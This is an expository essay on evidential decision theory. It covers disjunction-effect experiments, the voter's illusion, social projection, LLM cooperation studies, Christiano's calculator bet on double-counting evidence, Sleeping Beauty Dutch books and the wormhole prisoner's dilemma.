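Finnveden's argument also explains when an evidential decision theorist would try to keep her future self ignorant. New information might change whom she is correlated with, so that she later helps the wrong people or abandons the right ones. It might also reveal too much about her bargaining position. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of becoming powerful, and both would gain from an arrangement in which whoever becomes powerful helps the other. Once Alice knows she is the powerful one, she has no more reason to keep to the arrangement than the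 player who has lost Omega's coin toss.

If Alice can't bind her future self at all, evidence about influence is useful to her only if it bears on both today's Alice and tomorrow's Alice. She has no reason to find out that Carol can influence today's Alice if tomorrow's Alice will ignore that fact. She also doesn't want tomorrow's Alice to learn that she is subject to an influence that today's Alice isn't.

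Suppose that Dana, walking to the post office, believes that her reply is strongly correlated with the others' replies, but that hardly anyone else thinks about committing in advance. If she follows UDT, she has no need to commit on the way. She will cooperate whatever the postal worker says, because her original beliefs make her reply good evidence about the others' replies. If she follows EDT and can bind herself, she has to consider what doing so indicates about the other players. If it indicates almost nothing, she should bind herself to defect.

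## Experiments: choosing with and without knowledge of the other's choice

Dana meant to cooperate until she spoke to the postal worker. Once she had a forecast, she would have defected whatever it was. Some real players behave the same way, but psychologists disagree about whether they do so for Dana's reasons.

### One-shot games with three kinds of information

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, had 80 Princeton students play a series of one-shot games, each supposedly against a different student. The series included several prisoner's dilemmas, and each of these came up three times with the same payoffs. In one version, the player knew nothing about the other student's choice. In the other two, the experimenters told her before she chose that the other student had cooperated, or that he had defected. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect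 within Classical Probability*, give the results as defection rates, which correspond to these rates of cooperation:

| What the player knew | How often she cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other student had defected | 3% |
| The other student had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

Many familiar motives can't produce this pattern. A selfish player who follows CDT would defect in all three versions. A player who cooperates out of kindness has the same reason to do so in all three. Someone who likes to return favors would cooperate mostly when she knew the other student had cooperated. When she didn't know the other student's choice, she should cooperate at a rate between her rates in the two versions where she knew it.

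Evidential reasoning predicts more cooperation when a player doesn't know the other's choice. If she knows it, C is zero, so by EDT she should defect whether the other player cooperated or defected. If she doesn't know it, C may be above the threshold for cooperating.

The averages imply that players cooperated in at least one of the two informed versions in at most 19 per cent of cases (3 plus 16). Since they cooperated in 37 per cent of the uninformed games, in at least 18 per cent of cases the same player must have defected in both informed versions and cooperated in the uninformed one.

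Shafir and Tversky considered this a mistake. It violates the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which holds that if you would prefer an act whether you learned that an event had happened or that it hadn't, you should also prefer it when you don't know. Psychologists call such violations the *disjunction effect*. But an evidential decision theorist will not apply the principle to events that her own act is evidence about, just as she rejects the student's argument against studying for the exam. She can therefore cooperate without making a mistake when she doesn't know the other player's choice.

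*A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2009) lists three later studies that replicated the finding: Croson (1999), Li and Taplin (2002), and Busemeyer and two colleagues (2006).

The match with EDT is imperfect, however. Whenever the experimenters told a player what some student had done, she learned about the population her next opponent came from. By the 1/(n + 3) rule that applied to Dana, her C should have shrunk with each report, so a strict evidential reasoner would have cooperated less as the session went on. The pooled rates don't show whether the students' cooperation declined in this way.

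### Explanations without evidence

The same effect occurs when there is no other player. In an experiment from Tversky and Shafir's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), people imagined that they had just taken a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could take it again. Pothos and Busemeyer report that 69 per cent of those who believed they had won the first gamble played again, as did 59 per cent of those who believed they had lost, but only 36 per cent of those who didn't know. EDT can't explain this, because playing again is no evidence about how the first gamble turned out.

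Tversky and Shafir suggest that people look for a clear reason to act. Someone who has won a gamble may feel that she can afford to risk some of the money, and someone who has lost may want to win it back. Someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason, and declines to gamble again. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows that the other has cooperated can defect to get the highest payoff. If she knows that he has defected, she can defect to punish him and to avoid the lowest payoff. If she doesn't know what he chose, neither reason is definite enough for her to act on.

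They also found that the effect disappears once people notice that they would make the same choice after either outcome. That could distinguish the two explanations in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates for lack of a clear reason should switch to defecting when she sees that she would defect whichever choice she learned the other player had made. An evidential reasoner like Dana should keep cooperating, because she knew all along that she would defect after any forecast.

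Shafir and Tversky also considered that knowing the other's move may change a player's perspective. A player who knows it has only two outcomes to compare, one for each of her own choices, while a player who doesn't has to look at all four and may notice that mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Shafir and Tversky discuss *quasi-magical thinking* as well, in which people act as if they could influence an outcome although they know they can't.

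Hristova and Grinberg (2010), in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tested two of these ideas while tracking players' eye movements. Their participants played 80 games against a computer and knew that it tried to maximize its own payoff without seeing their choices. In some of the prisoner's dilemmas the payoffs were round numbers, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30, and in others they were awkward ones, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32. A second group also heard that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session began. The rates of cooperation were:

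| Game | Move unknown | Computer cooperated | Computer defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Awkward payoffs** | 27% | 11% | 12% |
| **Round payoffs** | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| **Awkward payoffs, moves fixed in advance** | 21% | 12% | 7% |
| **Round payoffs, moves fixed in advance** | 14% | 16% | 10% |

Only the first row shows a clear disjunction effect. Hristova and Grinberg conclude that the effect comes largely from the difficulty of the task, and that hearing that the moves were fixed suppresses quasi-magical thinking. Croson had earlier concluded that complexity plays no role, but tested this with games that weren't prisoner's dilemmas. The eye movements fit the idea about perspective, since players who knew the computer's move mostly ignored the payoffs it had ruled out.

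Neither change should matter to an evidential reasoner. In each of the games with round payoffs, a player gives up 10 points by cooperating and gains 60 if the other player cooperates, so an evidential reasoner should cooperate if C is above one sixth. The threshold is nearly the same with the awkward payoffs. A move made in advance can be correlated with a player's choice just as any other move can, as it is in Newcomb's problem.

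The experiment is still weak evidence against evidential reasoning in general. The first group had 33 people and the second had 27. With awkward payoffs, the gap between the uninformed rate and the higher of the informed rates was 15 points in the first group and 9 in the second, and this difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The computer moved at random, and players saw the result of every game. Even a player who at first thought the program reasoned like her would have had a C below one sixth after watching four of its moves, so an evidential reasoner would have defected in nearly all of the games that counted.

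Pothos and Busemeyer offer a different explanation: people tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they intend to do. A player who leans toward cooperating comes to think that the other player will cooperate too, unless she already knows what he did. As in evidential reasoning, her expectation follows her own choice, but the cause is a wish for consistency rather than an inference about similar people.

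Their model of this process uses the mathematics of quantum theory, because they think ordinary probability can't fit the results. If an uninformed player either expects defection and defects 97 per cent of the time, or expects cooperation and defects 84 per cent of the time, the overall defection rate has to lie between 84 and 97 per cent, but it was 63 per cent. In the quantum model, the two possibilities can interfere with each other, as waves do, and bring the overall rate below 84 per cent.

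Nasu and Maruyama reply that this argument treats every uninformed player as certain of the other's move, when most are probably unsure. Suppose that four fifths of players are unsure and defect 55 per cent of the time, while the rest feel certain and defect 95 per cent of the time. The overall defection rate is then 63 per cent. They prove that a model of this kind can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1, including any that the quantum model generates. So a model doesn't need quantum probability to reproduce the observed rates. But because their model could have fitted any such rates, it doesn't explain why unsure players cooperate more. Evidential reasoning is one of several possible explanations.

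### Acting to get a good sign

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that indicate good outcomes without causing them. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water, exercised, and then held it in cold water again. Some had heard that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others had heard the opposite. On the second trial, people's tolerance shifted in the direction they believed indicated a healthy heart. Most denied trying to change their tolerance, and they were more inclined than the others to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

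This is a laboratory version of Nora's problem with the gene, and the tickle defence applies here too. If a student knows she is keeping her arm in the water because she wants the good sign, her endurance is a sign only of that wish, so EDT wouldn't recommend it. The result could reassure the students only if they didn't notice why they had produced it.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe this in terms of observing and intervening. An action that people observe themselves taking can be evidence of its usual causes, but an action they take deliberately to get a certain result is not. They argue that people can treat a deliberate action as an observation only if the situation is vague enough to allow it, and they tested this in four experiments in which participants tracked dots on a screen.

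In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates to imagine supporting one of the parties in an election. They gave each student one of two theories: that the result depended on how many of each party's own supporters turned out, or that it depended on voters who supported neither party. A single vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but only under the first would a student's decision to vote be a sign that her party would win. Students given the first theory were more likely to say they would vote.

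Quattrone and Tversky call this the voter's illusion, but an evidential decision theorist can defend it more easily than the behavior in the cold-water experiment. Other supporters of a student's party may reason as she does, so knowing her own motive doesn't remove the correlation between her choice and theirs. The condition of a student's heart, like Nora's gene, isn't the result of similar reasoning.

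*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* makes this case for real elections. Its example is a voter in New Jersey, where the better candidate is more than 99 per cent certain to win. Her vote has almost no chance of changing the result there, but her decision may be correlated with those of similar people in closely contested states. One objection is that she already has so much other evidence, such as polls, that her own decision adds no further evidence about how those people will vote. The reply is that polls leave the result in contested states uncertain, and that they can reveal correlations as well as weaken them.

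The number of similar voters makes the reply stronger. Suppose the voter has seen a poll of a thousand people like her. By the 1/(n + 3) rule, her C with any one other person like her is only about 0.001. But if a million of them live in contested states, her voting is evidence of about a thousand more votes there. The paper cites an estimate that one vote in a contested state has a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, so a thousand votes would have a chance of about one in ten thousand.

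Other votes could offset these, because whatever brings her to the polls, such as a proposal to raise taxes, may also bring out the other candidate's supporters. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* accepts this possibility but considers it unlikely that the two effects would cancel exactly. Even a partial offset would weaken the case for voting, though, and if the other side's response is larger, EDT would recommend staying at home.

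### Expecting others to choose alike

The disjunction effect and the voting experiment would both make sense if people generally took their own choices as evidence about other people's. Psychologists call the tendency to expect others to respond as we do *social projection*. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues, covering 115 tests, which found that people who behave in a certain way think that behavior is more common than other people do. This may be because people spend their time with others like themselves, find their own response easier to bring to mind, or want others to share it. They may also be inferring how others will respond from a sample of one, their own response.

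According to the social projection hypothesis, people cooperate to the extent that they expect others to respond to the situation as they do. For a player who has seen nobody else choose, the rule that gave Dana's C gives a C of one third, because the player should expect two thirds of others to cooperate if she does and one third if she doesn't. A C of one third is enough for cooperation in many games.

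A survey taken after the game can't establish that players reason in this way. Suppose half of the players are optimists, who expect 65 per cent of others to cooperate, and half are pessimists, who expect 40 per cent. Each would expect the same whichever act she chose, so each has a C of zero. If the optimists cooperate because they like to return favors, and the pessimists defect, cooperators will report expectations 25 percentage points higher than defectors, but because the expectations caused the choices. Players could also adjust their expectations afterwards to justify what they did. To measure C, an experimenter has to ask the same player for two forecasts before she decides, one for each act she might choose.

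Critics also object that players in separate rooms choose independently, so the correlation that projecting players rely on doesn't exist. Defenders of the hypothesis answer that this objection confuses two correlations. Across the pairs in an experiment, the choices are uncorrelated once they have been made. But a single player who hasn't yet chosen, and doesn't know how common cooperation is, can reasonably expect it to be more common if she finds herself cooperating. The defenders claim only that evidential thinking is sound in social dilemmas, and agree with critics that it is magical in cases like the cold-water experiment.

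Projection could also come from experience. Pothos and Busemeyer mention an explanation by Chater, Vlaev and Grinberg that relies on Simpson's paradox. People play many games, and the payoffs encourage cooperation more in some than in others. Suppose everyone cooperates 80 per cent of the time in half of these games and 20 per cent of the time in the other half. Someone who pools all her experience will find that her partners cooperated 68 per cent of the time when she did and 32 per cent of the time when she didn't. These figures are the same as Rose's, with the type of game in place of the trait. A player who can see which type she is playing shouldn't use the 0.36 difference she has learned, just as Rose couldn't use it after her test.

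### Language models

In *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues gave four language models Shafir and Tversky's three versions of the prisoner's dilemma and their version of Newcomb's problem. They scored each model by how closely its choices matched those of the human players, with 1 for a perfect match. When the prompt didn't describe a person to imitate, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-flash both scored 0.694 on the prisoner's dilemma. Under the scoring formula, a program that always defects would get the same score, so the two models probably defected whatever they knew about the other player. On Newcomb's problem, Gemini-3-flash scored 0.650, which is what a program that always takes one box would get, since 65 per cent of the students took one box. Defecting against a stranger but taking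 one box is consistent with EDT, because a reliable predictor's forecast is much more strongly correlated with one's choice than a stranger's move is.

The models came closer to the human pattern when they first wrote a personality profile for an imagined participant and rated that person's trust, conflict and fear of exploitation. With this method, Gemini-3-flash scored 0.913 on the prisoner's dilemma. The score measures how well the model imitates people and is weak evidence of how it reasons when it chooses for itself.

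In Long and Teplica's *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), four models played a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. Some prompts described the opponents as "another AI agent" and others said that the model was playing against itself. The difference significantly changed how much the models cooperated. However, the game had many rounds, so a model could also cooperate to influence later contributions. Neither experiment measures C between copies. That would require many pairs of answers to differently worded one-shot games, to see whether one copy's choice helps predict the other's even after accounting for the wording.

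### From how people choose to how they should

The students in Shafir and Tversky's experiment didn't know when they chose that 37 per cent of uninformed players would cooperate. A player who had no idea how common cooperation was could have had a C well above the threshold. Someone who knows the figure learns nothing more about one player from another's choice, so for her C is zero. In Hristova and Grinberg's game, with payoffs of 100, 90, 40 and 30, a cooperator would average about 52 points against players who cooperate at that rate, and a defector about 62. This can be used to criticize the students who cooperated, but the experimenters' later knowledge doesn't make a student's estimate of C unreasonable.

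There is some evidence that such estimates are sound. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites work by the psychologist Joachim Krueger that found people tend to judge how common a response is more accurately after considering how they would respond themselves. A causal decision theorist can accept this finding, and even that most people reason evidentially, without changing her view of what they should do, because the number of people who disagree with her doesn't settle that question.

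For someone who already follows EDT, the experiments bear on the size of C. Dana's choice is evidence mainly about people who find evidential reasons persuasive, and Shafir and Tversky's players chose as an evidential reasoner might in at least 18 per cent of cases. Suppose that 18 per cent of strangers reason as Dana does, and that her choice is a perfect guide to theirs and no guide to anyone else's. Her average C would then be 0.18, which is above the 0.13 she needs in the donation game and below the one third that Rose needs to give away her cap. But if most of those players cooperated only because they lacked a clear reason to defect, as Shafir and Tversky thought, Dana's average C could be well below 0.13, in which case she should defect.

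## The calculator bet: impartial values and counting evidence twice

Rose and Dana cared only about their own winnings, and new information mattered to them because it could weaken the correlation between their choices and other people's. New information causes a different problem for someone with impartial values, who may count the same evidence twice if she forms her beliefs in the usual way and then applies EDT. The researcher Paul Christiano devised a simple bet to show this, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the usual way of forming beliefs against his argument.

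Let X be the statement that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. Ines initially thinks X is 50 per cent likely to be true, then checks it with a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. The calculator displays "true". Someone now offers her a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs her $1,000 if it is false. If only her own money is at stake, her expected return is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000, a loss of $9.01, so she should refuse.

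Suppose, though, that the universe is large enough to contain N copies of Ines, all with the same question and the same kind of calculator, and that she cares about the total winnings of all the copies. If X is true, 0.99N of them have seen the answer "true". If X is false, only 0.01N have. Those who saw "true" are in exactly her position and will choose as she does, so her C with them is 1. If she bets, they all bet, and together they gain $0.99N if X is true and lose $10N if it is false.

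If Ines first updates on the calculator's answer and then applies EDT, she gets

0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ +$0.88N

and takes the bet. If she uses the probability she had before she saw the answer, she gets

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N ≈ −$4.5N

and refuses.

### Where the evidence enters twice

Ines would risk up to $9,801 to win $1 under the first method, as if she were 99.99 per cent sure of X. She would risk up to $99 under the second, which fits a confidence of 99 per cent. The first method counts the calculator's answer twice. The answer makes the odds on X 99 to 1 when she forms her belief, and it favors X by another factor of 99 when she adds up the winnings, because 99 times as many copies see "true" if X is true, so the combined factor is 9,801.

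To see that this is a mistake, suppose that 1,000 copies consider two such statements, one true and one false, and bet whenever they see "true". On the true statement, 990 of them win $1 each. On the false one, ten lose $1,000 each. As the updated probability implies, 99 per cent of the bets win, yet together the copies lose $9,010. The 99 per cent figure already reflects that more copies see "true" when it is the right answer.

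The error requires both updating and counting the other copies. This is the most Ines would risk to win $1 under each combination:

| | Updates on the answer | Uses the prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts all copies who saw "true"** | $9,801 | $99 |
| **Counts only herself** | $99 | $1 |

In the last cell, the evidence isn't counted. A selfish person who follows UDT avoids that result, because she evaluates the policy of betting after seeing "true", and she is 99 times as likely to use that policy if X is true. An impartial causal decision theorist belongs in the lower left cell. She cares about the other copies, but her bet has no effect on them, so she can safely update.

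It also matters that X is a mathematical statement, which is true for every copy or for none. If each calculator instead showed how a coin had landed in its owner's room, about half of the copies would see "heads" and 99 per cent of those would be right, however Ines's own coin had landed. She could not infer from her answer how many others had seen the same, so she would refuse the bet even after updating.

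### From impartial values to updateless choice

Christiano thinks the count of copies has to stay, because an evidential decision theorist who cares about everyone must add up the results for all those who choose as she does. So he gives up the update instead. He thinks an impartial follower of EDT should calculate with her prior probabilities, and the evidence will then have its proper effect through the number of copies who share it. In his view, what we call updating describes that calculation, so updating beforehand as well would mistakenly count the evidence twice.

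This argument for UDT doesn't depend on what anyone would have committed to in advance, and it also gives an impartial person a reason to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. In a very large universe, Omega's coin lands heads for about half of her copies and tails for the rest. If her paying is evidence that they would all pay, they gain an average of $4,950 each, which is also the expected value of committing before the toss. Even if she is certain that her own coin landed tails, she can count this gain because the copies who receive the $10,000 are real people she cares about.

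Christiano uses another case to show that a selfish person can't reason this way. Someone is split into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses hers, she loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses hers, nothing happens. As long as neither copy knows which one she is, even a selfish copy should press under EDT, because she expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

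Then each copy sees her letter. If A is selfish and updates, she knows that pressing would cost her a dollar and gain her nothing, so she doesn't press. If she is impartial, she presses, because B's $2 gain outweighs her own $1 loss. Once they know their letters, the selfish copies have opposing interests, but the impartial ones still want the same thing.

For selfish people, then, Christiano treats updatelessness as a question about values or identity, namely whether A cares about someone who was the same person a moment ago and has since seen a different letter. An updateless A acts as if she does. Armstrong (2011) likewise argues in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that such problems have no definite answer until we know how much the copies value each other.

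### Which other people to count

Ines counted only the copies who saw "true". One objection is that she should also be able to predict those who saw "false". Suppose they can make the opposite bet, winning $1 if X is false and losing $1,000 if it is true, and that they take it if she takes hers. Whether or not X is true, 0.99N copies then win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, for a total loss of about $9N. Since this total doesn't depend on the probability of X, she refuses whether she has updated or not.

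Other statements can have the same effect. Suppose N more copies are using their calculators on a different statement, and those who see "true" will bet if Ines does. She has no evidence about that statement, so she expects them to lose about $4.5N. That outweighs the $0.88N she expects from bets on X.

So Ines makes the mistake here only if her choice is evidence about a fairly narrow group. But a wider group doesn't always prevent the mistake. If the organizer offers bets only to copies who saw "true", and only on X, there are no other bets to include in the sum, and she accepts again. In some cases, a wider group even creates the problem.

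### Evidence from one's own existence

Whether Ines counts the evidence twice also depends on what she infers from the fact that someone with her evidence exists. Philosophers call such inferences *anthropic* and study them with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her on Monday only. After tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has no memory of Monday. When Beauty wakes, how probable should she think heads is? *Halfers* answer one half, because she knew all along that she would wake. *Thirders* answer one third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

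*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares three general rules. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you favor a possible world in proportion to the number of observers in it who have your evidence. This makes Beauty a thirder. Under the broad form of the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you favor a world in proportion to the share of all its observers who have your evidence. Under the minimal form of SSA, you only rule out worlds where nobody has your evidence.

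Ines becomes 99 per cent sure of X under either SIA or broad SSA, and then counts the copies as well. Under minimal SSA she stays at 50 per cent, because in a very large universe some copy will see "true" whether or not X is true. If there were only one Ines, she would also reach 99 per cent under minimal SSA, but she would have no other copies to count. Minimal SSA therefore leads her to the right bet whether there are many copies or only one Ines.

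Thirders who follow EDT have the same problem as Ines. *Operationalizing FDT* points out that they will bet on tails at odds of 4 to 1, because they think tails is twice as probable as heads, and Beauty makes the bet twice after tails. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example in which this reasoning costs her money. At each awakening, Beauty can choose Left, which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. Always choosing Left is worth 2.5 on average, and always choosing Right is worth 2. But an evidential thirder compares ⅓ × 5 with ⅔ × 2 × 2 and chooses Right.

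The philosopher Rachael Briggs constructed a *Dutch book* against her, a set of bets that she accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 if the coin lands heads and loses $14 if it lands tails, which is slightly favorable. At each awakening, she can take a bet that loses $19 if the coin landed heads and wins $6 if it landed tails. An evidential thirder expects to gain ⅔ × $12 − ⅓ × $19, or about $1.67, so she accepts. If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

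An evidential halfer and a causal thirder would both refuse the bets offered at the awakenings. Briggs proved that both are safe from Dutch books if Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. The evidential halfer counts the two awakenings in her payoffs, while the causal thirder counts them in her probabilities. Theorists still use both pairings. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), for example, studies CDT with a general form of thirding and EDT with a general form of halving. A halfer who follows CDT doesn't count the second awakening in either her payoffs or her probabilities, and she is vulnerable to a different Dutch book. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfers, responds that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem.

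SIA and EDT together also make some strange plans look good. Suppose someone cares only about how much money reaches a charity. She can donate $10 or buy the charity a $10 lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100. She can also arrange for a machine to make 1,000 copies of her present state of mind if the ticket wins. If she plans to do this, then under SIA she is probably in the world with the copies, so her probability of winning is 91 per cent. The ticket therefore seems to be worth $91 to the charity, but people who carry out this plan raise only $1 on average.

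### White, black and grey rooms

The minimal rule seemed to protect Ines, but it does so only if her choice is no evidence about people who have seen something different. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, by Vincent Conitzer, gives a case where the rule fails. Beauty now wakes on both days, and on Tuesday she again doesn't remember Monday. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's color. Before the experiment, she can bet on grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can bet on "opposite".

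| | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet before the experiment** | +22 | −20 |
| **Bets in white and black rooms** | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| **Total** | −2 | −2 |

The first bet is favorable. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. It may be a white Monday before a grey Tuesday, a white Monday before a black Tuesday, or a white Tuesday after a black Monday. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely, so the probability of "opposite" is two thirds. The colors are symmetrical, so if she bets in a white room, she will also bet in a black one. By EDT she expects ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she accepts. She does the same in a black room, and is certain to lose 2 overall.

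Seeing white walls rules out the case where Beauty's room is black on Monday and grey on Tuesday, in which betting in the black room would have lost her 24. So when she considers betting in black rooms, she counts only the cases where it pays. An updateless Beauty uses the prior probabilities, by which a policy of betting in both white and black rooms is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, so she refuses.

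She could also avoid the losing bets by supposing that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The case doesn't depend on memory loss either. He replaces the single Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account, one who wakes only in white rooms and one who wakes only in black rooms. Each wants to increase the total, as an impartial person would, and they make the same losing bets.

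Conitzer considers this a serious problem for EDT. It is at least as good a reason to stop updating, since updateless EDT avoids the loss. But *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives a case where using the prior probability of a coin toss isn't enough to make someone updateless. Ten people enter a room. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone with a jacket can take a bet that wins some prize after heads and loses $1 after tails. All ten care about the group's total, so they should bet only if the prize is more than $10.

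Suppose C between any two of them is 0.5, because unconscious differences may affect their choices. Someone who sees her own jacket and leaves the probability of heads at one half counts her own loss after tails and half of the nine other losses. These total $5.50, so she bets for any prize above that, which is too low. If she updates by SIA, she considers tails ten times as likely as heads and demands $55, which is too high. To get the right answer, she has to evaluate her policy from before anyone had a jacket and include the cases in which the coin lands heads and somebody else gets the jacket. Her policy is then evidence about ten times as many bets after tails as after heads, whatever the value of C, and she asks for $10.

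### The case for updating anyway

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* denies that these losses show a mistake. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the bets that complete the Dutch book. If she wakes without having done so, she is like the player who has already lost Omega's coin toss. She has to decide using her current beliefs, and given those beliefs, the bet is a good one.

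The post also objects to letting values determine beliefs. Double counting occurs only if the decider follows EDT and cares about her copies. If Ines avoids it by not updating, her confidence in X depends on how altruistic she is, even though her altruism is irrelevant to the arithmetic.

She can meet that objection by separating what she believes from how she chooses. If asked whether X is true, she can say she is 99 per cent sure. When she has to bet, she can choose the policy that gives the best total by her prior probabilities. The post grants that under updateless EDT, rules for updating make no difference to what anyone does. It is still disputed whether an impartial person should choose by the prior when her present beliefs favor a different act.

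The calculator bet supports the prior only up to a point. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π that Ines can't yet compute. Omega asks her for $100 if the digit is odd, and would have paid her $10,000 if it were even. Ines then learns for certain that it is odd. No copy of her anywhere receives the $10,000, so her concern for real people gives her no reason to pay. She would pay if she acted on her original probabilities, but the minimal rule tells her to rule out the even case and refuse, and she counts no evidence twice in doing so. Christiano suspects that such cases rest on a confused idea of existence, because if Omega predicts Ines by going through her reasoning, it is unclear in what sense she is absent from the even case. Someone who rejects this further argument can still agree with him about the calculator.

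### Evidence from one's own reasoning

If Ines shouldn't update on a calculator's answer, perhaps she shouldn't update on a proof she finds herself either. Suppose there are two independent mathematical statements, each with a probability of one half, and let X now be the claim that both are true. Half of the copies try to prove one statement and half try to prove the other. Each copy succeeds if its statement is true, and none has time to try both. Ines proves hers, so her probability for X rises from 25 to 50 per cent. She can now take a bet that wins her $1 if X is true and loses her $1.50 if it is false.

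If X is true, all N copies have found a proof and will bet if she does. If X is false, only the half who worked on her statement will bet. After updating, she expects to gain 0.5 × $N − 0.5 × $0.75N = $0.125N, so she bets. By the original probabilities, the same policy loses $0.125N on average, because it gains $N where both statements are true, loses $0.75N in each of the two cases where exactly one is true, and makes no difference where neither is.

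This resembles Conitzer's case, with the two proofs in place of the white and black rooms. It has the same weak point, because Ines has to regard copies who proved the other statement as being in her position. If she counts only copies who proved the same statement as she did, she refuses the bet. This assumption, which the calculator bet doesn't need, makes the case against updating on one's own reasoning somewhat weaker.

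Giving up such updates would also be a greater loss, because someone who ignored everything she had worked out since some early moment would have to choose her policy before she had thought about much. *Operationalizing FDT* therefore suggests giving up only updates on observations. It finds that FDT has the same double-counting problem as EDT, since both credit a decision with what many agents do, and it applies the same remedy to both. Under that remedy, Ines may rely on a multiplication she does in her head but must treat one done by a calculator as an observation, a boundary the post calls "arbitrary and ugly".

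## The wormhole prisoner's dilemma: kindness, correlation and reciprocity

Ines could add up her copies' winnings because they all cared about the same total. In another example, from *Three reasons to cooperate*, Christiano (2022) imagines players who may have almost nothing in common. Two civilizations that have never met before, and will never meet again, see each other through a wormhole. Each sends one person to play a single prisoner's dilemma, with their lives at stake. Vera plays for our civilization and Oru for the other.

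A player who cooperates accepts a 1 per cent risk of dying. A player who defects exposes the other player to a 2 per cent risk. Ignoring the tiny chance that both risks strike the same person, the probabilities of death are:

| | Oru cooperates | Oru defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Vera cooperates** | Vera 1%, Oru 1% | Vera 3%, Oru 0% |
| **Vera defects** | Vera 0%, Oru 3% | Vera 2%, Oru 2% |

Vera is one percentage point safer if she defects, whatever Oru does. But if both defect, each faces twice the risk they would face if both cooperated.

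*The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier post, calls the usual presentation of the game fake because readers can't help feeling some sympathy for a second human prisoner. Christiano's version uses an alien opponent to weaken that sympathy, and also quantifies it.

### Kindness and correlation in a single game

Let K, for *kindness*, be how much Vera values Oru's survival relative to her own. She might value his life for its own sake, or because of what he would go on to do and how his death would affect the people around him. If she cooperates, she takes on one point of risk and spares Oru two points, which are worth 2 × K to her. So if K is above 0.5, kindness alone is enough reason to cooperate, under both CDT and EDT.

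An evidential decision theorist also counts the correlation. If Vera cooperates, Oru is more likely to cooperate by the amount C, and his cooperating spares her two points of risk. On average she gains 2 × C points. She should therefore cooperate if 2 × K + 2 × C is more than 1, or

K + C > 0.5

This is a slight simplification. When Oru cooperates, he takes on a point of risk, so if Vera cares about him, she should subtract K × C. If K and C are equal, each has to be about 0.27 instead of 0.25. The correction is negligible when either number is small.

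The threshold of 0.5 comes from the ratio of the two risks. If defecting endangered the other player a hundred times as much as cooperating endangered oneself, K + C would only have to exceed 0.01. Christiano is fairly confident that Vera should cooperate at some ratio like this, unless she wants Oru to die. He therefore thinks the disagreement is about quantities.

C could be above zero because Vera and Oru are in the same odd position. Both have left their everyday lives to spend a day deciding how nice to be to an alien, and neither knows yet where that will lead. Christiano doubts that C is exactly zero but thinks it may be extremely small, because much of what Vera has already seen may screen it off. For example, if she has watched 97 other people play prisoner's dilemmas, her C is 1/100 by the rule that applied to Dana.

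He favors UDT for altruistic people because of the double counting in the calculator bet. He expects C to be larger for someone who follows it. An updateless Vera would use the C she had before she watched anyone, which is one third under Dana's rule. With a K of 0.25, she would cooperate, while a Vera who had updated on the 97 games would defect.

Not every alternative to CDT gives her this larger figure. One commenter on the post expects the effect to be minor under FDT, because even small differences between two people's procedures might break the link between their decisions. Christiano replies that he means the updateless version of EDT.

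### Reciprocity

If Oru is very unlike Vera, C could be close to zero. But he might still understand her well, and his policy might be to cooperate only with people he predicts will cooperate with him. Vera's choice is then evidence about his prediction, which determines what he does. The resulting difference in the probability that he cooperates is R, for *reciprocity*. If Vera counts R separately, C should include only the rest of the correlation, to avoid double counting.

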